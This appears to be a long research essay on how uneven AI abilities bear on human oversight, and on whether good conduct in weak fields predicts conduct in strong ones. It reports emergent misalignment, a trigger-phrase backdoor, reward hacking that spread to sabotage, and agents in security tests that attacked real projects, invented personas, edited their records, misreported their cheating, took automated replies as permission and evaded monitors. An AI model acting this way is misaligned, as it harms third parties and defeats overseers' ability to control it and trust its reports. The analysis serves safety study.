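The results on deception are less comforting. In one group of questions, an AI trading agent received an insider tip and then reported to its manager. People were better than Sonnet at recognizing honest reports, but not at catching dishonest ones. Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 honest reports that people judged correctly, while people wrongly flagged only two that Sonnet judged correctly. But Sonnet caught four dishonest reports that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed.

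Xu and colleagues found that people were good at noticing manipulation and the kinds of fraud they know from everyday life, such as an assistant trying to get personal details from them. AI was better at noticing technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. This is a problem for anyone who wants people to oversee an AI that writes software, because people are worst at noticing the technical harms they most need to catch there.

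### Knowing where without knowing when

If people know where an AI is weak, they may not have to catch its errors. Suppose a company uses an AI for 1,000 jobs and it gets 60 wrong, with 50 of those errors among 100 jobs that anyone can recognise in advance. The company can give those 100 jobs to people. If the people get 5 wrong, the total drops from 60 errors to 15 without anyone detecting an AI error. If the 60 errors are spread evenly instead, handing over 100 jobs removes about 6 errors and adds 5.

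Some evidence supports dividing work this way. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though the researchers warn that this is only a correlation.

It is harder to recognise in advance which questions a person should answer. Shi and colleagues turned the patterns Xu and colleagues had found in AI's weaknesses into instructions, and had a language model decide from each question alone whether to give it to a person or an AI. This method scored about 5 points higher than the AI alone on one test of deception, but about 7 points lower on questions about world cultures. Averaged over the eight datasets, it scored about a point lower, a difference well within chance, so the patterns from one set of tasks didn't help overall on another.

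A company can at least estimate how many errors its reviewers miss. Margondai and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 20 of 50 planted errors and also flag 30 real ones, there are probably about 75 real errors in total, of which 45 got through. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. People will tend to plant mistakes that a person would make, so the estimate is likely to be too low for an AI whose mistakes look different.

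All of this concerns honest mistakes, which occur where the system is weak. An agent that wanted to do harm could choose where to do it. If it knew that reviewers read its long negotiations closely but skim its code, it would have good reason to negotiate carefully and hide the harm in the code.

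## Does good conduct where AI is weak predict conduct where it is strong?

An AI agent that is weak at negotiating but strong at coding could negotiate carefully while hiding harm in the code it writes. Its employer might then trust the code because of the agent's excellent record as a negotiator. Most people wouldn't trust a politician with power just because he was pleasant before he had any.

People offer three explanations when such a politician turns vindictive in office. Power may change people, so that the job turns a decent official into a bad minister. It may reveal what they already wanted, in which case he had behaved well only out of caution. Or it may attract people who mean to abuse it, in which case decent officials seldom become ministers.

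### Power and dishonesty in people

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues put volunteers in charge of small groups and let them decide how much real money everyone received. Leaders could raise their own earnings by choosing a payout that lowered the group's total. Leaders with more followers or more freedom to choose did this more. In a second experiment, the more honest leaders behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time.

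This suggests that power changes people. The two experiments agree, but the same team ran both, and a laboratory game is very different from ten years in office. Related research has a poor replication record. A famous 2010 study reported that standing in an expansive pose raises testosterone and makes people take more risks, but a 2015 experiment with nearly five times as many people found neither effect.

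The evidence on whether power attracts dishonest people is mixed. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang had students in India roll a die 42 times in private and paid them more for higher numbers. The researchers couldn't detect any single lie, but a student who reported far too many sixes was almost certainly cheating. Students with suspiciously high totals were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues then used a similar dice game in Denmark, where corruption is rare, and found the opposite. The results may differ because of what people in each country expect to get away with in a government job.

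The three explanations don't apply equally well to AI. A model's internal settings normally stay fixed once its developer releases it, so years in a powerful job can't gradually worsen its conduct as they might a minister's. AI systems don't apply for jobs, but developers choose which version to release, and this can have a similar effect. Suppose two versions of a system each solve 60 of 100 test problems honestly, and one of them also cheats on ten others without anybody noticing. The company releases the version that cheats because it scored 70 and the other scored 60.

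Of the lessons about powerful people, the idea that power reveals what an agent already wanted needs the least adjustment to apply to AI, because an AI system, like a person, could behave well out of caution rather than decency.

### Comparing a system with itself

It is hard to tell which explanation is right about a particular minister, because over the years in which he gained power he also grew older, made enemies and got used to people agreeing with him. An AI system with uneven abilities can be strong at code and weak at long negotiations at the same time, so its developer can give it similar chances to break a rule in both fields and compare what it does.

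The comparison is easy to misread, since a system may behave well in its weak field only because it doesn't notice that it could behave badly. Here is an invented example.

| | Negotiation (weak) | Code (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a chance to cheat | 100 | 100 |
| Chances the system notices | 20 | 80 |
| Chances it takes | 2 | 8 |
| Share of noticed chances it takes | 10% | 10% |

The system is as honest in code as in negotiations, but it cheats four times as often in code because it sees more opportunities there. Someone who had watched only the negotiations would have judged its character correctly but greatly underestimated how much it would cheat in code.

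A clean record in the weak field may therefore mean very little. Suppose one system in ten would misuse its coding ability. A trustworthy system has a 95% chance of a clean record in negotiations, because it sometimes breaks a rule by accident. An untrustworthy one that rarely spots a chance to cheat there has a 90% chance. After a clean record, the probability that the system is untrustworthy is

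$$\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9+0.9\times 0.95}\approx 0.095.$$

A clean record lowers the probability that the system is untrustworthy from 10% to 9.5%. If untrustworthy systems were clumsier and kept a clean record only 30% of the time, the probability would drop to 3.4%.

Weakness can also make conduct worse. A student who can't answer the exam questions has the strongest reason to copy. The temptation to break the rules is greatest for an agent that is skilled enough to break them but not skilled enough to do the job within them, and an AI system with uneven abilities will often be in that position. For example, an AI negotiator might have lost track of its promises but still be able to forge a convincing email.

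Comparing a system's conduct in a field where it is strong with its conduct in one where it is weak can show whether conduct varies with ability, but not what the system would do if no human check remained. However well an AI writes code in a test, somebody can still switch off the computer it runs on, and it still needs people for the things it does badly. A system waiting for real power would therefore have a reason to behave well in both fields.

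### Bad conduct that spreads

Conduct in one field could predict conduct in another if both came from something general in the model, similar to a person's character. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence that conduct in different fields can have such a shared source. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code.

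The retrained model gave hostile or harmful answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time. It recommended dangerous things to bored users and argued that AI should enslave people. The original model never gave such answers to the same questions. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 included a newer model that gave them about half the time.

Skill at writing bad code doesn't seem to cause the effect. According to the summary of the experiment in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't arise when the training examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational. A student who requests insecure code for a security class gets the same code as a user the assistant is deceiving, so the model apparently learned something from the deception about how to treat people in general.

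Betley and colleagues also trained a version of the model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. This version gave hostile answers to other questions only when they contained the phrase too. Someone who tested it without knowing the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

A November 2025 follow-up from Anthropic is closer to how developers train models. Researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming exercises, such as making tests pass without solving the problem, and then trained it on exercises where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting that kind of cheating, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time.

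The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chat but continued to misbehave in tasks where it acted as an agent. This shows that a model can have a good record in one setting and still behave badly in another, even after training meant to fix both. The result doesn't compare weak areas with strong ones, though, because chat isn't a weak area for a language model.

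These experiments suggest that bad conduct is more informative than good conduct. If a system cheats at programming exercises, its developer has reason to worry about everything else it does, but polite chat is little evidence of how a system will behave in other tasks.

### Misconduct in a strong field

Hacking is one of the things AI does best. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested sometimes cheated in its security tests by taking an action that was out of scope or explicitly forbidden in order to succeed. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit to cheating.

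A week later, AISI discovered something more serious in tests where it asked seven models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given the models access to the real internet so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters developers use to block dangerous hacking.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond the scope of the test and took a total of 19 actions targeting real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

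Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine Mythos 5 runs were affected.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to this, a split this favourable to Sol would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But that calculation assumes the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

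In AISI's next test, language models simulated everything the agent dealt with, so no real people were involved (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI again turned off the filters. A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed one on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

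AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

### A good record elsewhere

Astra's record in other settings would have led people to expect the opposite. OpenAI tested it in realistic browsing and office environments and found it significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, destroy data or get around controls. In OpenAI's simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol.

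In one OpenAI security test, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI figures quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But in another test of staying within bounds, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete a forbidden attack.

Astra is strong at both coding and hacking, but its conduct differed between them, though a manager would put the two kinds of task in the same category. Its conduct therefore doesn't simply get worse as its ability increases. This makes it hard to predict an AI's conduct in a strong field from its conduct in a weak one, since even its conduct in another strong field was a poor guide.

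Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) provide an even closer comparison in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's follow-up to the July incident. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it direct questions.

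After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. After a section headed DO NOT ATTACK was also added, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this part of the investigation often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

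Hypocrisy may be the wrong description of a model that calls an action wrong and then takes it, because many of the attacking models never considered harm while they were working. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs that included an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When Mythos 5 did consider who its target was, it often decided on bad grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants.

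Bad reasoning of this kind can also keep misconduct off a model's record. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring software would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look justified.

### Ability, training and test conditions

Clearer instructions and a solvable task might well have prevented some of the 19 actions, but some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI accepts that in some of the July runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. OpenAI points out that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain how they could use the open internet.

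The missing filters explain less than they seem to, because a filter blocks an action only after a model has attempted it. Switching the filter off affects which actions get through much more than which ones the model attempts.

Anthropic's search for other cases is the best evidence that the setting affects conduct. Besides the AISI incident, Anthropic knew of four others in which its models had reached real systems. It scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. All four came from security tests by one outside company, which had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. So this behaviour looks rare outside such tests, although a Claude model could overlook the same problems as the models it was reviewing.

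Test conditions also can't easily explain why some models behave worse than others in the same test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the July incident from a particular point with different models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. Since they all started from the same point, the cause must lie in the models, and different training is a natural candidate. However, Mythos 5 was continuing its own earlier work, which might have made it more likely to carry on.

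Greater ability is the other possible explanation, and Astra is certainly more capable than Sol. AISI reported in December that Astra broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run and Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network has no deliberately planted way in.

That difference makes the September figures harder to interpret, because completing an attack takes both willingness and skill. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Astra completed 97% of its attempts while Sol completed 21%. Then

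$$0.30\times 0.97\approx 29\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.30\times 0.21\approx 6\%,$$

which would produce roughly the rates that AISI found, even though the models were equally willing. AISI also reports that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities more often than Sol, such as creating fake identities. These take less skill than a complete attack, so Astra was probably readier to try as well.

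GPT-5.5's results depended heavily on where the test began. It completed no attacks in September, when it had to come up with the idea itself, but it often went ahead in the October replays, which began with the malicious code almost ready to submit.

Ability probably limits which kinds of misconduct a model can carry out, but it doesn't make misconduct inevitable. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, a newer and very capable model, didn't attack in any of the replays that Järviniemi and colleagues ran. They think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be being tested. They left Astra out of the replays because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

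A model is presumably best at recognising tests in the fields it knows best, just as an expert hacker is more likely than a beginner to notice that a network is fake. Developers could therefore have less reliable evidence about a model's conduct in its strongest fields than in its weak ones, where it is less likely to know it is being watched.

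## How long will the unevenness last?

An AI system's weaknesses give people some control over it, because it needs their help with whatever it does badly and is less likely to recognise a test in a field it doesn't know well. People can build safeguards that rely on these weaknesses if they last for decades. But if developers soon repair them, any lesson that depends on them will stop working, and people who think lessons about powerful people still apply to AI will lose one of their main arguments.

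Fixing an AI system's weaknesses could also make the lesson about deterrence apply better to it. A threat doesn't deter an agent that forgets it, so a system that kept track of its own future would be easier to deter, provided it wanted something that people controlled.

### Why it might last

In her 2025 talk, Toner suggested that AI might keep getting better while staying bad at important things. She attributed the unevenness to four differences between tasks and added a point about relationships.

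One difference is how easily somebody can check the result. Developers improve models partly by rewarding their successful attempts at problems. This works well for mathematics and code, because a computer can score the answers. A plan for a child's summer is much harder to score, because it has to take into account camps of different lengths, their reviews and the plans of the child's friends.

Tasks also differ in whether anyone can give the model the information it needs. A program is text, so a user can paste it in. But one of Toner's colleagues manages grants at Georgetown University through several clumsy websites. Some of the guidance is out of date, and she has to know whom to ask for an exception and stay on good terms with them.

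An AI used on the open web or in a war meets people who want to trick it, for example by hiding instructions in a page it reads. A scientist's AI assistant works with people who want it to succeed.

The last difference is between mental and physical work, and many desk jobs are partly physical. An event planner can do most of her work online, but she will probably do it worse if she can't walk around the venue. One reader of Toner's talk had taught an electronics laboratory course by video during the pandemic and found it nearly impossible.

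Toner argues that AI can already get on well with one person by text. Handling a video call full of people with different interests, and keeping their trust for years, is a different skill that AI may develop much later.

These weaknesses don't all protect people equally. An AI system trying to take power would face people doing their best to trick it, so weakness in hostile settings would be a handicap. Weakness at tasks whose results are hard to check protects people less. A computer can easily score an attempt to break into a network, so training that relies on automatic scoring favours one of the abilities that matter most for gaining power. And where nobody can score an AI's work well enough to train it, people will also struggle to supervise that work.

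Toner doesn't claim that any of these weaknesses is permanent. She thinks AI could remain uneven and still eventually surpass people at most or all things, and cause a lot of disruption before then.

### Memory and bottlenecks

Ethan Mollick adds memory to the list, because language models don't permanently learn from the tasks they do. Toner (2025) explains in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* that a model learns during training and can use whatever text a user gives it, but developers have no good method for learning in between. A human assistant, by contrast, gradually gets better at her job and remembers a conversation from six months ago when it becomes relevant. Mollick writes in One Useful Thing that if this problem is harder to solve than researchers expect, AI could become superhuman at many things and still never do everything people do.

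Mollick uses "bottleneck" to mean a weakness that holds up a whole task. Some have nothing to do with AI's ability. AI might propose promising drugs ten times faster, but it would still take time to recruit and monitor patients for clinical trials, and a regulator would still have to approve each drug.

Bottlenecks are also where AI companies concentrate their work, and once they solve one, everything it held back can improve at once. Mollick calls such a bottleneck a "reverse salient", a term he borrows from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that the development of electrical systems often stalled on a single problem. For example, AI had been able to summarise a book for over a year, but its slides were dull because it had to build them by writing code. In late 2025 Google released an image model good enough to draw each slide as a picture, and the slides suddenly improved.

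Mollick's account supports both sides. He expects unevenness to remain, because each advance has so far left new gaps for people to fill. But he expects particular weaknesses to disappear with little warning, so a safeguard that relies on one of them could suddenly fail.

### Do abilities rise together?

People who expect the weak abilities to catch up can point out that models tend to improve at many things at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of benchmark scores, which looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. One such sum captured about half of the variation, and its main benchmarks all had positive weights. Researchers call such a sum a general factor.

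How much the general factor captures depends on how closely the scores move together. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated. If every pair among $K$ tests has the same correlation $r$, the general factor captures a share of the variation equal to

$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}.$$

A single factor explains 25% of the variation in scores on four unrelated tests, and about 92% if the tests correlate at 0.9. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a share of about 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 and tested on four benchmarks. Tests of human intelligence typically give 40% to 60%. The share fell to 64% for models released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. This might reflect growing specialisation, but the last group contained only four models.

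A general factor can be large even if the abilities are unrelated. Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, taller children are better at arithmetic because older children are both taller and better at arithmetic. Similarly, newer AI models are generally better than older ones at everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a typical correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and warns that comparing models released years apart inflates such correlations.

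More importantly, a general factor shows that scores rise together, but they can still rise to different levels. Suppose four successive models score 60, 70, 80 and 90 on mathematics and 5, 7, 9 and 11 on household chores. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated and one factor captures all of the variation, but the gap between them grows from 55 points to 79.

The factor also covers only the abilities people have tested. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor captured 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten popular benchmarks, and took this partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Studies with other tests have produced different results. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) needed three factors to describe 29 models. The *ADELE technical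 blog* explains such conflicts by noting that finding factors this way requires tests covering most of the relevant abilities, which psychologists took decades to develop for people.

Benchmarks mostly cover work that is easy to score, which is also the easiest work to train models to do. Rising scores are therefore weak evidence that models are getting better at running a meeting or keeping a supplier's trust, and they could easily make untested abilities look better than they are.

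### One ability or many?

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one.

Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent one in a second, much weaker pattern in the scores. Anthropic's models were better at carrying out tasks on a computer than their overall level predicted, and worse at vision and perhaps mathematics. This matched the company's priorities, and the extra work on coding hadn't made the models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

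This difference matters a lot for how far lessons about powerful humans apply to AI. In the contingent world, an AI minister could stay excellent at budgets but very bad at judging plots for a long time, because no customer pays developers to improve its judgment of plots. In the deep world, getting better at budgets would also make the minister better at judging plots. In either world, developers will probably invest in fixing weaknesses that make AI less useful. One of these is losing track of long jobs, which currently gives people a good deal of protection.

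In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan expects AI to need a lot of practice inside real organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences, so progress there would be slow. Cotra worries that AI companies could build a system that learns new tasks as flexibly as a person, almost entirely from simulations and their own internal use. They discuss testing which view is closer to the truth by looking at how well skills learned from games, code and simulations transfer to messier work such as booking flights. Narayanan agrees that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view. But a proper test requires knowing what a model has already seen in training, and outsiders don't know that.

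### Could AI repair its own weaknesses?

AI research is largely writing code and running experiments, which AI does relatively well. If AI could do all of it, companies could have it work on each remaining weakness in turn. Toner mentions this as a common argument that unevenness will disappear, and says it might be right. Morris and colleagues expect unevenness to last, but concede that a sufficiently advanced system might be able to teach itself whatever it lacked.

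The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the automated researcher would lack the ability it was supposed to invent. People have failed for most of a century to find a way to make machines learn as people do, and he doubts that a million copies of a system without basic learning abilities would find one.

This objection is weaker than it sounds, because inventors often build things that can do what the inventors can't. The programmers who wrote the first chess program to beat the world champion could not have beaten him themselves. Patel is right only if AI research requires the missing ability. It may well, since a researcher has to learn from months of failed experiments. Toner's 2025 talk lists other obstacles, including errors that people have to check for, poor judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, and experiments that have to happen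 in the real world.

Experts disagree. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop with participants from AI companies, government and universities. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards very advanced systems or slower progress that levels off much earlier. The organisers warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because each side interprets it using different assumptions.

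Suppose, for example, that AI does its share of the research a hundred times as fast as people. One forecaster thinks this share will eventually reach 99%, and another thinks it will stop at 70%. When the share is 50%, both predict that research as a whole will go about twice as fast, so they agree about everything they can observe. They disagree only about what happens later, when the first expects research to go about 50 times as fast and the second about three times as fast.

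### The record so far

The fastest recorded improvement in an area where AI was weak is on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the rule-finding puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. The best AI scores rose from about 3% in May 2025 to over 90% in July 2026. Anyone who relied on AI being bad at this kind of reasoning as a safeguard would have had about fourteen months to replace it.

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tracked a wider set of abilities across six of Google's Gemini models. It used equivalent algebra puzzles in words and in pictures, along with other visual tests.

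| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra puzzles in words | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| Algebra puzzles in pictures | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 29% | 62% | 80% |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 53% | 63% | 80% |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues emphasise how uneven the growth was and call the ability to organise a visual scene "largely stagnant". That description fits the first few models better than the last two. Scores on the picture puzzles caught up completely with scores on the word puzzles, though partly because the word puzzle scores had almost no room left to improve. The tests have no human scores for comparison, so they can't show whether the weak abilities have reached human level.

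*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, includes people as well as models. It estimates four separate skills, because most people do almost perfectly on puzzles like ARC-AGI and hardly better than guessing on advanced science questions, while many models do the opposite. It estimates that by August 2026 the best models had passed every human group on science questions and were about level with skilled non-specialists at long computer tasks. On abstract puzzles they were still behind experts, but would catch up with specialists by spring 2027 and with the top human performers by mid-2028 if the trend continued. These dates are uncertain because the analysis had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker, and four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently.

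Reliability is harder to assess. On METR's tests, a model released in late 2025 completed 27-minute tasks 80% of the time. A model that METR added in May 2026 did the same for tasks of about four hours, though the set of tasks had changed in between. That is very fast progress, but 80% is a low standard for work that matters. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) reports, citing Stanford's AI Index, that agents failed about a third of the time on structured benchmarks.

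Higher standards of reliability take longer to reach. If an agent fails at a constant rate, the task it can complete half the time is about 69 times as long as the one it can complete 99% of the time. Closing that gap takes about six doublings of task length, which would take about two years at one doubling every four months, or three and a half years at one every seven months. AI could therefore do a job half the time years before anybody could depend on it. An agent that can safely retry may need only the lower standard, though a principal needs the higher one.

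Robots have shown no jump like the one on ARC-AGI-2. Their 12% success rate on household tasks is a single measurement, so we can't tell from it how fast they are improving, but the delivery robots that Lee expected to spread everywhere still hadn't done so six years later. Part of the reason is that robots can't practice as easily as software. A thousand copies of a program can attempt a million one-minute puzzles in about 17 hours. A thousand robots could load a million dishes in the same time, but somebody would have to provide a thousand kitchens and keep unloading the dishes. Patel thinks a system that learned as people do would largely solve robotics. Without such a system, he expects that companies will have to collect data in a thousand different homes.

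When the jaggedness index covers only two tasks, the upper limit on one test's scores can make it look as if models' abilities are becoming more even. In an example from Morris and colleagues, the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between two Gemini models. Once the newer model had scored 75% on the puzzles, the index had to fall however much the model had improved at mathematics, because even a perfect mathematics score would have left the index at only about 1.0.

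### Catching up without evening out

AI's unevenness and its weaknesses can end at different times, though people often treat the two endings as the same event. The invented scores below show how many standard deviations each system is above or below the human average.

| | Mathematics | Keeping track of a long job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System with a weakness | +4 | −2 | 6 |
| More advanced system | +12 | +1 | 11 |
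| Poor but even system | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The more advanced system is much more uneven than the first, but it is better than the average person at both tasks, so nobody could control it by relying on its poor memory. Mollick attributes a similar view to the writer Tomas Pueyo, who expects the unevenness to stop mattering because AI will improve quickly while human ability stays roughly the same. If every ability ends up above the human level, lessons that rely on a weakness no longer apply, even if the system is still uneven.

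Some lessons would stop applying even earlier, because an agent can do without people's help on a task before it matches them at it. If a technician repairs a machine in two hours and a robot takes ten, the robot is far below human level. But an AI system with enough robots could keep its machines running without the technician.

An AI can also remain dependent on people after it overcomes a weakness, if a rule requires it. A drug company needs the regulator's approval however good its scientists are, and a bank can require a person's signature on large payments an AI makes, even if the AI never makes mistakes. This dependence lasts only as long as people can enforce the rule, which is harder if the AI can forge the signature.

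The order in which weaknesses disappear also matters. Toner compares AI's progress to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box, where the temperature eventually evens out but hot and cold patches swirl around for a long time first. Five abilities can reach human level in 120 different orders. If AI learns to manage long plans before robots become useful, it will still need people for physical work, but it would be better at persuading or tricking them into helping. If useful robots come first, an AI system may need fewer people but still lose track of what it is doing, which would make it more likely to cause an accident that nobody could easily stop.

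A safeguard that relies on an AI's weakness therefore needs regular testing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends testing each new model on anything earlier agents were found unable to do, because abilities missing from one generation have appeared in the next. Yearly tests would be too infrequent for some abilities, since one that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.
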